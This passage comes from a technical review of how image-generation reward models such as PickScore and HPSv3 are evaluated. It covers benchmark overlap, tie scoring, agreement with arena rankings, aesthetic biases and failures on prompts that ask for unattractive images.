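On each of the three older test sets, the version trained on data from the same dataset did best. Its advantage was about 2 points on HPD v2, 3 to 4.5 points on ImageReward and 6 points on Pick-a-Pic. The larger advantage on Pick-a-Pic makes sense because its users judged images they had requested themselves, while the other two datasets used paid annotators. Some users may also appear in both Pick-a-Pic's training and test sets, because Kirstain and colleagues kept the test prompts out of the training set but not the same users' choices for other prompts.

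MPS is an exception to the pattern. It was trained on neither ImageReward nor HPD v2, yet it did slightly better than the ImageReward model on ImageReward's test set and than HPS v2 on HPD v2. Its dataset, MHP, is large and includes some prompts from DiffusionDB, which may have helped. But MPS reached only 63.1% on Pick-a-Pic.

### Predicting choices without the prompt

The LAION predictor doesn't use the prompt, but it gets 76.8% on HPD v2, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward and 65.1% for CLIP, which was trained only to match images with text. A scorer can therefore predict most choices in HPD v2's test set from the images alone.

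One reason is that the labellers were told to prioritize appearance. Another is that many of the pairs are very uneven in quality. Wu and colleagues included images from five new generators in the test set to check whether HPS v2 would generalize beyond the four in its training data (CogView2, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0). But the new generators were mostly weaker than those four. According to their breakdown, HPS v2 averaged 89% accuracy on pairs with one image from a new generator and one from a training generator, and 75% on pairs with both images from training generators. The mixed pairs make up about half the test set, so including the new generators made the test easier.

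On Pick-a-Pic, the LAION predictor scored 56.8%, the same as the random baseline, probably because of the scoring rule. Each model's threshold for predicting a tie was tuned, and a weak scorer does best by calling every pair a tie. If 68 of the 500 test pairs are ties, this strategy earns one point for each tie and half a point for each of the other 432 pairs, which totals 284 points, or 56.8%.

A scorer that never predicts ties would need to be right on 250 of the 432 decided pairs, or 58%, to do as well. The predictor's 57.4% on ImageReward would fall just short of that, so it may be about as useful on Pick-a-Pic as on ImageReward, with the tie rule hiding its small contribution. Nearly all the images in both datasets come from Stable Diffusion and its variants. They differ less in quality than HPD v2's images, so appearance alone predicts the choice less well.

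### Are the figures comparable?

In the first table, the Pick-a-Pic figures for CLIP, the LAION predictor, ImageReward, HPS v1 and PickScore come from Kirstain and colleagues, who gave half credit for ties. The figures for HPS v2, MPS and HPSv3, which they didn't test, come from Ma and colleagues, who don't explain how they treated ties.

Leaving out ties could easily change the ranking. PickScore's 70.5% could rise to as much as 74% on pairs that aren't ties, slightly above HPSv3's 72.8%.

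Another problem is that HPSv3 has an advantage on all four test sets, because its training data includes pairs from the same datasets. Each of the other models has this advantage on one test set at most. HPSv3 trained on 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPD v2 and 120,000 from ImageReward, which together make up nearly half of its 1.52 million pairs. The table therefore can't show how well HPSv3 transfers to an unfamiliar dataset.

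Ma and colleagues randomly selected the 120,000 ImageReward pairs from a dataset of about 137,000, and they don't specify whether they excluded the test pairs first. A large overlap is unlikely, though, because HPSv3 would then probably have scored much higher than 66.8% on that test. HPDv3's test set is also a weak test of transfer, because only two of its generators, CogView4 and PixArt-Σ, are absent from the training data, and they contributed only 400 images each.

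Overlap between training and test data can have a large effect on accuracy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example from VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging text answers about images. Of its 1,247 pairs, 326 also appear in a training set called RLAIF-V. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of these right, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on them. On the other 921 pairs, the fine-tuned models did no better than the others. The overlap therefore raised their overall accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points.

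### Pairs with a known flaw

Some researchers build test pairs in which one image has a specific, checkable fault. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, did this for several qualities:

- For prompt faithfulness, a vision-language model selected pairs from three public datasets in which one image had the wrong object, attribute, action, position or count.
- For artifacts, the researchers took images of people and objects, then blurred them or had a model redraw a hand, face or other part badly.
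- For safety, they had GPT-3.5 remove the most toxic words from violent or disturbing prompts and generated an image from each version. They also took sexual images and covered the explicit parts with other objects.

People then checked the pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent, leaving out pairs that the scorer called a tie.

| Scorer | Prompt faithfulness | Artifacts | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
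| CLIP | 59.5 | 68.4 | 33.3 |
| LAION predictor | 52.7 | 92.5 | 53.6 |
| ImageReward | 64.7 | 81.8 | 38.7 |
| PickScore | 64.6 | 89.6 | 42.2 |
| HPS v2.1 | 70.1 | 93.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0 | 96.7 | 95.1 |

The LAION predictor does not take the prompt as input, so it is close to chance on prompt faithfulness, but it detects artifacts about as well as HPS v2.1. These artifacts were added on purpose, and those that generators produce may be harder to detect. On safety, CLIP and the three reward models usually scored the unsafe image higher, possibly because it matched the prompt better.

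The treatment of ties has a large effect here too. GPT-4o was right on every safety pair for which it named a winner, but it got only 35.3% right when ties counted as errors, so it must have called nearly two thirds of the pairs ties. On prompt faithfulness, counting ties as errors lowers HPS v2.1 from 70.1% to 47.3% and PickScore from 64.6% to 58.8%, which reverses their order. Some published figures look wrong. For example, Claude 3 Opus has a higher accuracy on prompt faithfulness with ties counted as errors (57.1%) than with ties left out (55.9%), which is impossible if both figures cover the same pairs.

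The order of the images can matter even more for models that compare two images at once. InternVL-Chat 1.5 was right on 75.8% of the faithfulness pairs when the better image came first and on 34.8% when it came second.

### Recent generators and harder pairs

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving the judges each pair in both orders and counting both answers. Its text-to-image test has 1,000 pairs, with images from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The prompts come from the test splits of five existing benchmarks and often involve spatial relationships, written text or several objects with different attributes.

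| Scorer | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | General model | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General model | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 60.3 |
| HPSv3 | Trained on preferences | 60.2 |
| UnifiedReward | Trained on preferences | 59.8 |
| PickScore | Trained on preferences | 58.6 |
| HPS v2 | Trained on preferences | 54.7 |
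| ImageReward | Trained on preferences | 54.0 |
| CLIPScore | Image-text similarity | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General model | 50.4 |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so HPSv3, UnifiedReward and PickScore are effectively tied. HPSv3 led PickScore by 11.3 points on HPDv3 but leads by only 1.6 points here, so most of the gap on HPDv3 probably arose because HPSv3 was being tested on its own dataset.

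The best general models clearly outperform the specialized reward models, but preference training can still help. Hu and colleagues point out that UnifiedReward scores 9.4 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model that the tested version was built from. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are much more capable than Qwen2.5-VL-7B to begin with.

These accuracies are lower than the same judges would get on ordinary pairs, because the researchers removed easy ones. Nine general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first judged every pair in both orders. The researchers dropped a pair if at least 90% of these answers were the same. This makes the test better at separating good judges from one another.

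The human figure, by contrast, may be too high. Three professional annotators judged each remaining pair, and the researchers removed pairs whose ratings differed widely, averaged near the middle of the scale or had a tied majority, which left only about half. The annotators agreed on 95.3% of the final text-to-image pairs, but their own ratings had determined which pairs were kept. A new person judging the same images might agree with the labels less often. The gap of about 21 points between Gemini 3 Pro and people is therefore hard to interpret.

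Accuracy on this benchmark seems to predict how useful a model is for best-of-n selection. Hu and colleagues had seven general models choose the best of eight outputs and found a correlation above 0.8 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the selected outputs. When GPT-5 chose among images from FLUX, the score on a test of prompt faithfulness rose from 73% to 79%. The experiment didn't include PickScore or HPSv3, so it is less clear whether the correlation holds for specialized reward models.

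Asking the GPT and Gemini models each question nine times and taking the majority answer raised their accuracy by only about a point on average across the benchmark's four tasks. Most of their errors are therefore consistent rather than random.

In October 2026, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reported that a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6% across the same four tasks when it gave its judgment in text, and 59.9% when a small added network turned its features into a score. On the benchmark's reasoning task, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points when the researchers put the prompt and response in a single message instead of two. Differences of this size between papers may therefore come from the test software rather than the reward models.

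### Why accuracy falls

Hu and colleagues suggest that older reward models do badly because they trained on images from older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 2.1. This probably explains part of the drop, but HPSv3, which also trained on images from the newer FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, did barely better than PickScore.

*HPSv3++* (2026), which introduces a successor to HPSv3, offers some evidence about unfamiliar generators. It measures how much scores vary among images made for the same prompt. With the original HPSv3, the standard deviation was 2.79 for Qwen-Image, which was new to the model, and 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training on Qwen-Image pairs raised the Qwen-Image figure to 5.63 and left the Stable Diffusion figure almost unchanged. Close scores make it harder to choose between images, but wider gaps don't guarantee a more accurate ranking. Stable Diffusion 1.5's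 images may also differ more in quality.

Accuracy depends even more clearly on how similar the two images are. Hu and colleagues compared pairs from the same generator with pairs from different ones:

| Judge | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% |

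Best-of-n selection and fine-tuning usually compare images from a single generator. But every pair in HPD v2 contains images from different sources, as does every human-annotated pair in Ma and colleagues' HPDv3. High accuracy on these datasets therefore overstates how well a reward model will choose among one generator's images.

HPSv3++ addresses both problems with new training data. Its developers used Qwen-Image to make six images for each of about 185,000 prompts and had people compare images for the same prompt. The model reached 79.1% accuracy on pairs judged for aesthetics and 88.1% on pairs judged for prompt faithfulness. On HPDv3, it reached 86.7%, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3.

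The results on the new pairs are probably too high. The developers compared the human labels with the predictions of HPSv3 and a general model, and discarded every pair where both models disagreed with the label. This removed 29% of the aesthetics pairs and 34% of the faithfulness pairs. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but others may have been real preferences that the two models failed to predict. If HPSv3++ did no better than chance on the discarded pairs, its accuracy on all the aesthetics pairs would be about 71%.

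The improvement on HPDv3 may also come partly from recognizing generators. One component of HPSv3++ estimates from the image how capable its generator is, and this estimate is often enough to pick the preferred image on a test that mostly compares images from different generators.

The prompt determines what a scorer has to check. If it asks only for a portrait of a panda, both images will probably match it, and the more attractive one will usually win. A prompt for three pandas to the left of a red bicycle also requires the scorer to count objects and compare positions. Su and colleagues found that HPSv3 picked the correct description of objects' positions 85.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for PickScore. But HPSv3 did much worse on their tests of visual understanding than the vision-language model it was built from. Training on preferences seems to have weakened abilities that harder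 prompts require, which may be one reason strong general models do better on those prompts.

Finally, annotators with different instructions can choose different images from the same pair, as in the panda example. A reward model that has learned one rule for choosing will appear to make errors on choices made under another. Written criteria like those of Jin and colleagues make the rule explicit, but a scorer like PickScore has no separate input for those criteria.

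No study has varied these four factors one at a time, so their individual contributions are unknown. Multimodal RewardBench 2 differs from HPD v2 in all four and also leaves out easy pairs.

### What a sound test needs

A test of transfer should use prompts, generators and raters that are absent from the reward model's training data. Removing exact duplicate prompts isn't enough if the remaining prompts come from the same collection. The new generators should be at least as good as those in the training data, because weaker ones can make the test easier, as they did in HPD v2. Evaluators should also report accuracy separately for pairs of images from the same generator, since these pairs are the most relevant to best-of-n selection.

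Testing a reward model requires new raters because the model can learn the habits of a small group. The same team of 50 people labeled HPD v2's training and test sets, so a high score on that test set may partly reflect the team's taste. Researchers should publish the raters' instructions with the results.

The human baseline should come from people whose votes didn't help decide the labels or select the pairs. For example, ten people could judge each pair, with the majority of nine as the label and the tenth person's choice as the human prediction. Repeating this with each person in turn would give an average human accuracy to compare directly with the model's. Pairs that people disagree on should stay in the test, with results reported separately for clear and contested pairs.

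The test also has to be large enough to detect the differences researchers want to measure. At an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 4 points with 500 pairs and 3 points with 1,000. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 9,200 pairs.

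## Do reward models rank image generators as people do?

Reward models are usually better at ranking generators than at choosing between two images. For example, ImageReward picked the preferred image in only 58.6% of HPDv3's test pairs, but its ranking of 11 generators had a correlation of 0.77 with people's ranking. A ranking averages over many prompts, so errors can cancel out unless most of them favour the same generator. In that case, adding prompts only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

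### When errors cancel out

Suppose people prefer generator X's image to generator Y's for 60% of prompts, and a reward model agrees with them 60% of the time, both when they prefer X's image and when they prefer Y's. The model then prefers X's image for 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of prompts. X's lead is smaller than it was with people, but X still ranks first given enough prompts.

Now suppose the reward model favours vivid colours, and Y's images are more vivid. It matches people's preferences on 50% of the prompts where they prefer X and on 75% of those where they prefer Y. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, but it picks X for only 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 40% of prompts.

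| | Errors spread evenly | Errors favour Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Prompts for which the model picks X | 52% | 40% |
| Chance that X ranks first with 100 prompts | 66% | 2% |
| Chance that X ranks first with 1,000 prompts | 90% | almost 0% |
| Chance that X ranks first with 10,000 prompts | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Pairwise accuracy therefore can't show whether a reward model will rank generators correctly. That requires a comparison with people's rankings.

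### The early evidence

The first comparisons between reward models' rankings and people's date from 2023 and involved few generators. Kirstain and colleagues tested nine generator settings and found that PickScore had a correlation of 0.917 with people's rankings, while FID had a correlation of −0.900.

The Pick-a-Pic paper also reports a harder test, with about 14,000 choices by Pick-a-Pic users covering 45 settings of four generators. PickScore's ratings of these settings correlated at 0.790 with ratings based on the users' choices, compared with 0.670 for HPS v1, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP-H. PickScore had an advantage because it had learned from choices made in the same application.

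Xu and colleagues ranked six generators themselves, using the best of ten images from each generator for each of 100 prompts. ImageReward's average scores put the generators in the same order (a rank correlation of 1.00), while CLIP reached 0.60 and FID 0.09. CogView2 was easy to place because it won only 74 comparisons, while the others won between 340 and 507. Without it, CLIP's correlation would fall to 0.30.

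The prompts also affected the ranking. On MS-COCO captions, ImageReward ranked DALL·E 2 first instead of third, and its correlation with the same human ranking dropped to 0.77. Nobody had judged images for those captions, so the change in ranking may not be an error.

For *HPSv3*, Ma and colleagues compared 11 generators on 12,000 prompts:

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy on HPDv3 | Rank correlation with people |
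|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6% | 0.30 |
| LAION predictor | 59.9% | 0.76 |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| HPS v2 | 65.3% | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 0.94 |

The LAION predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, ranked these generators about as well as ImageReward did. On HPSv3's scale, Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages −0.24 and Kolors 10.55, while the top four generators are within 0.3 points of one another. HPS v2 gave three of those four the same score. A reward model can achieve a high correlation on such a list largely by scoring the weak generators low, but a developer choosing a generator usually wants to compare the strong ones.

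### How arenas turn votes into ratings

Arenas provide human rankings of newer generators. Their ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A gap of 1 between two Bradley-Terry scores equals about 174 points on this scale, and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

The Elo system, which comes from chess, updates the ratings after every vote. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, give the rule as

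new R_A = R_A + K · (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E_A is the predicted chance of winning, and K sets the size of the step. Suppose A has 1,200 points, B has 1,250 and K is 32. A's predicted chance is 43%, so A gains 18 points by winning or drops 14 by losing.

The result depends on K and on the order of the votes, so Kirstain and colleagues shuffled their users' choices 50 times and averaged the correlations. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Elo rankings of AI models varied greatly with the settings, whereas the Bradley-Terry method has no settings for users to choose.

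Large arenas fit all the votes at once instead. If W_ij is the number of times generator i beat generator j, the software looks for the ratings that maximize

Σ W_ij · ln P(i beats j)

Arena's *FAQ* says that this method is efficient and can easily include other factors, such as style. Arena also filters out low-quality votes and publishes separate rankings for different kinds of prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the same kind of fit to votes from the company's own evaluators. It warns that its margins of error may be too narrow, because the calculation treats votes on the same prompt or by the same person as independent.

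As with reward-model scores, only the differences between ratings matter, so ratings from separate fits aren't comparable. GPT Image 2 (high) leads one version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* with 1339 points, but has 1171 in a later version. The generator didn't necessarily get worse, since the voters and the zero point of the scale can both change.

Even millions of human votes may not be enough to rank similar image generators reliably. On 16 December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had 3.8 million votes on 37 generators. The ratings from fifth to ninth place ran only from 1157 to 1149, and the generator in fifth could have ranked anywhere from fourth to tenth, so a reward model that orders these five differently isn't clearly wrong.

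### Comparisons with recent arena rankings

Few published results allow a direct comparison between reward models and arenas for recent text-to-image generators. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports its generator's HPSv3 and aesthetic scores and its fourth place on Artificial Analysis on 28 May 2026, but one generator isn't enough to tell whether two rankings agree. Only FLUX.1-dev and Infinity appear in both HPSv3's list and the Artificial Analysis ratings of September 2025, which are reproduced in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025). Both rankings put FLUX.1-dev slightly ahead of Infinity.

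The clearest test, *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), covers image editing and uses a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the judge. The model compared edited images from seven generators in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. If its two answers conflicted, each image got half a win. The judge agreed with people on only 63.6% of pairs in a separate test, but the ratings based on its choices had a rank correlation of 0.86 with LMArena. Scoring each image separately gave a correlation of 0.36.

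That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging in pairs, because the separate scores came from a different judge, GPT-4.1, and mostly from other papers. In a larger test with a 32-billion-parameter judge, the correlation with LMArena was 0.87 on basic edits but 0.50 on prompts that combine several reference images. Li, Qu and colleagues suggest LMArena's prompts are simpler.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues provide another check with generators from 2026. They used two general models to compare their fine-tuned generators with the originals, and visitors to Arena then voted on them.

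| Fine-tuned generator | Win rate, Gemini-3.5-flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 | Win rate implied by Arena ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 66% | 57% | 60% |
| Ideogram 4 | 55% | 62% | 53% |

Both judges correctly predicted that each fine-tuned generator would beat the original, but they disagreed about which one had improved more, and GPT-5.4 was wrong.

Arenas also differ from each other. Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image was 25 points behind Nano Banana 2 in the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' ranking, but 93 points behind on Arena on 4 September 2026. Those gaps correspond to Nano Banana 2 winning 54% and 63% of the time. Different prompts and voters could explain the difference. Because the rankings disagree, a reward model can't match both exactly.

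### What a high arena rank can hide

Long prompts contain more details than most voters will check when choosing the image they prefer. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 310 such prompts as a test, selected from those that Arena's visitors wrote between January and March 2026. They average about 430 words.

Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions and recorded which ones depend on others. For a panda in a white lab coat holding a smoking flask, the list might be:

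1. Is there a panda?
2. Is there a lab coat?
3. Is the lab coat white? (depends on 2)
4. Is there a flask?
5. Is the flask smoking? (depends on 4)
6. Is the panda holding the flask? (depends on 1 and 4)

If the image has no flask, questions 4, 5 and 6 all count as "no", and the image scores 3 out of 6. Without these dependencies, a judge might give credit for smoke elsewhere in the picture.

Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions. In a separate check on 1,810 questions, it had 93.0% accuracy compared with a human annotator. The table shows the results for 11 generators with their Arena ratings:

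| Generator | Questions answered "yes" | Arena rating | Arena order among the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 85.5% | 1244 | 1 |
| Grok Imagine | 84.9% | 1170 | 3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 79.6% | 1242 | 2 |
| Recraft V4 | 78.7% | 1109 | 10 |
| Wan 2.6 | 76.8% | 1132 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 76.8% | 1152 | 4 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 72.2% | 1115 | 9 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 68.0% | 1148 | 6 |
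| Imagen 4 | 65.9% | 1130 | 8 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 60.9% | 1151 | 5 |
| Ideogram 3 | 52.3% | 1049 | 11 |

Across all 11 generators, the correlation between Arena rank and prompt-faithfulness rank is about 0.64, so Ban, Xie and colleagues go too far in concluding that a high Arena rank doesn't predict faithfulness. The same three generators lead both rankings, and the same one is last in both. Among the other seven, however, the correlation is about −0.4, so Arena rank doesn't help in choosing the most faithful of them.

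Changing who wrote the questions made little difference. With GPT-5.4 in that role, no generator moved by more than one place.

Ban, Xie and colleagues suggest that voters sometimes value appearance over fine details. Similarly, Liang, Li and colleagues observed that strongly stylized images appeal to people at first glance. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports simulations in which ratings rose with the attractiveness of the faces.

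But the prompts differ too. Prompts in a random sample from Arena were, on average, about a quarter as long as those in *Arena-T2I Hard*, so skill with very long prompts may hardly affect a generator's overall rating. Votes on just these 310 prompts would help separate the two explanations.

The share of "yes" answers can also serve as a reward for fine-tuning. Ban, Xie and colleagues added it to PickScore, after rescaling both rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within each group of images made from the same prompt. The rescaling kept either reward from dominating because of its scale. Training on the sum raised the share of "yes" answers on *Arena-T2I Hard* from 32.8% to 40.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 44.6% to 52.9% for FLUX.1-dev.

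### Ranking a generator by the score it trained on

A generator that has learned to raise a reward model's score will rank well on that score, whether or not its images are better. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where raising an imperfect score makes results worse by the standard the score is meant to approximate. A ranking based on the same score would not show that decline.

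Ban, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several reward models. Training on HPSv3 raised the average HPSv3 score by 33%, so HPSv3 would rank the new version above the original. But Gemini 3 Flash chose the new version in only 32.9% of comparisons, and the new version's faithfulness score fell by about 14%.

They also had people compare each version with the one trained on PickScore and the yes/no questions. People didn't compare the other versions directly with the original, but the Bradley-Terry model gives an estimate:

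| Reward used for training | Win rate against the original, Gemini 3 Flash | Win rate against the original, estimated from people's votes |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 52% | 50% |
| HPSv3 | 33% | 43% |
| ImageReward | 33% | 6% |
| PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward 2.0 | 38% | 35% |

People's votes support the conclusion that training on HPSv3 or ImageReward made this generator worse. They also show a weakness in the automatic judge, which rated the two versions equally bad although people liked the ImageReward version far less. Such training doesn't always make a generator worse, since FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv3 was about level with its original, at 50.7%.

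Ranking with a different reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because many of them share a starting network or training data. Even HPSv3 was influenced by the LAION aesthetic predictor, which Ma and colleagues used to choose the photographs for its training data, HPDv3, keeping the top 10% in each category. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, found that other public reward models scored a model trained on data labelled by HPS v2 above most competitors. The researchers suspect that these reward models share biases. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since training on four reward models at once still made the images worse.

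Choosing which version of a generator to report can create a similar problem. Ban, Hsu and colleagues saved five versions during each training run and reported the one that Gemini-3.5-flash rated best on 1,000 prompts. The win rates based on Gemini's ratings for those same prompts are therefore probably slightly too high.

Their Arena results are less circular, because people cast new votes on the images. But the reward model was trained on earlier Arena votes, and the training prompts also came from Arena. The higher ratings are good evidence that Arena's visitors prefer the new versions, but a test on Artificial Analysis, which has its own evaluators, would better show whether other people do too.

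## Which styles and subjects score highly whatever the prompt asks?

The LAION aesthetic predictor gives its highest scores to realistic landscapes, city views and portraits, and much lower scores to abstract art and pictures of objects. It doesn't receive the prompt, so it favors the same styles and subjects whatever the prompt asks for. Some reward models also score a clean, bright picture above the dark or blurred one the prompt asked for, even though they receive the prompt.

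### Art that passes the LAION filter

Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, the minimum for LAION's most selective subset, which researchers often use to fine-tune image generators. Those 177 included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints.

| Museum department | Images | Scored 6.5 or more | Median score |
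|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 (1.5%) | 5.73 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 (0.4%) | 4.86 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 (0.2%) | 5.40 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 (0.2%) | 4.93 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | 4.72 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 | 4.65 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 4.56 |
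| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 4.29 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect Western taste. Much of the difference between collections probably comes from the medium, though, because European sculpture and decorative arts scored almost as low as the African and Islamic collections. The researchers acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures could partly explain the difference. Comparing works in the same medium, such as Islamic and European paintings, would help separate the two effects.

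They also scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. Most of these works are by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, so cultural differences matter less here.

| WikiArt group | Images | Scored 6.5 or more | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 (11.7%) | 5.97 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 (4.9%) | 5.90 |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 505 (3.8%) | 5.87 |
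| Nude paintings | 1,923 | 3 (0.2%) | 5.45 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 4.94 |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 (97%) | 7.09 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 (99%) | 6.94 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 (0.1%) | 5.51 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 5.17 |

Cortès and Blanchard both painted French city scenes, and their work greatly raises the result for cityscapes. If WikiArt counts all their paintings as cityscapes, only 3.9% of the other cityscapes score at least 6.5, about the same share as for landscapes.

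A recognizable scene or person seems to matter more to the score than resemblance to a photograph. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score is better described as a measure of photorealism, but some of their results don't fit that description. Impressionist paintings passed about as often as portraits, and the museum's European paintings passed seven times as often as its photographs.

Lower cut-offs also exclude work in these styles. More than half of WikiArt's abstract paintings score below 5, the minimum that developers used for much of Stable Diffusion's training and for *MONET*.

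### What the captions mention

Taylor and colleagues also examined the captions of the 1.2 billion web images that the predictor had scored at 4.5 or more. For each of a list of words, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the 6.5+ subset:

PMI = log( P(word and subset) / (P(word) · P(subset)) )

The subset contains about 0.05% of the images, so a word that appears in a million captions should appear about 520 times in the subset by chance. Its PMI is positive if it appears more often than that and negative if less often.

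Captions that mention women were more likely than chance to be in the subset, while those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were overrepresented, and Jews and Muslims were underrepresented. Captions that mention Asian or African people were more likely to be included than those that mention European people. The researchers caution that captions often don't mention that a person is white, so this last difference may not reflect how the predictor scores images of these groups.

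They also warn that PMI is a relative measure. The words for "white" and "Latino" both have a PMI of −0.95, but the first appears in 9,617 of the subset's captions and the second in 26. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 captions, just 2.5% of the subset. "Gay" appears in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none.

The predictor never receives the caption, so these associations must come from the images. For example, captions about women may accompany more portraits, and captions about men may accompany more product photographs. Taylor and colleagues interpret the result as a "male gaze", but the low scores of WikiArt's nude paintings suggest that the predictor doesn't simply favour images of women's bodies. Scoring otherwise similar pictures of men and women would be a better test.

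### When the prompt asks for an unattractive image

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models accept deliberately unattractive images. For each of 300 MS-COCO captions, they chose two to four qualities, such as lighting, colour or detail. A language model rewrote the caption to ask for the "bad" end of each quality, as described in VisionReward's labelling guidelines. Ten image generators produced one image from the original caption and another from the rewritten one.

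A large vision-language model decided which of the two images fitted the rewritten prompt better, and the researchers removed ties. The model's judgments agreed well with people's (weighted kappa 0.80). The reward models then scored both images with the rewritten prompt.

| Scorer | Gave the better-fitting image the higher score |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 85.3% |
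| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS v1 | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Only HPSv3 did worse than chance. PickScore did as well as GPT-5 Chat, so Guo and colleagues are too harsh on it when they describe the reward models as performing very poorly. PickScore's creators had noticed that it sometimes scores the prettier image above the more faithful one, but it did so fairly rarely here.

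CLIP and BLIP, which were not trained on preferences, were the most accurate. The prompts were therefore not too difficult for small models, and training on preferences probably lowered the other models' accuracy.

HPSv3 can score an ordinary image far above one that follows the prompt. When a prompt asked for poor lighting, little background detail and a noisy picture, the image that followed it scored 0.17, while the ordinary image scored 11.56. In another example, the image that followed the prompt scored 11.89 and the ordinary one scored 14.56. Under the basic Bradley-Terry formula, even that smaller gap corresponds to a predicted 94% preference for the ordinary image.

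Guo and colleagues found a similar result for emotions. They generated pictures of happiness and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 gave the matching image the higher score 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures for HPS v2 were 70%, 64% and 88%.

A generator can acquire the same preference through fine-tuning. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1-dev fine-tuned to raise its HPS v2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, the image it made when asked for an unattractive one matched that prompt no better than the image it made from the ordinary caption. It could produce happy faces but usually failed when asked for angry, fearful or sad ones.

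### Real photographs and paintings

Guo and colleagues tested real photographs because generated images might score badly for imitating blur or grain poorly. They selected 2,928 photographs from AVA that seemed to use such effects deliberately, and generated a clean image with the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, even when the prompt asked for the effect. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for the look of damaged or old film.

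Only the clean images in this comparison were AI-generated, so HPSv3's scores may partly reflect the polished look of generated images. Using clean photographs of the same subjects would avoid this problem.

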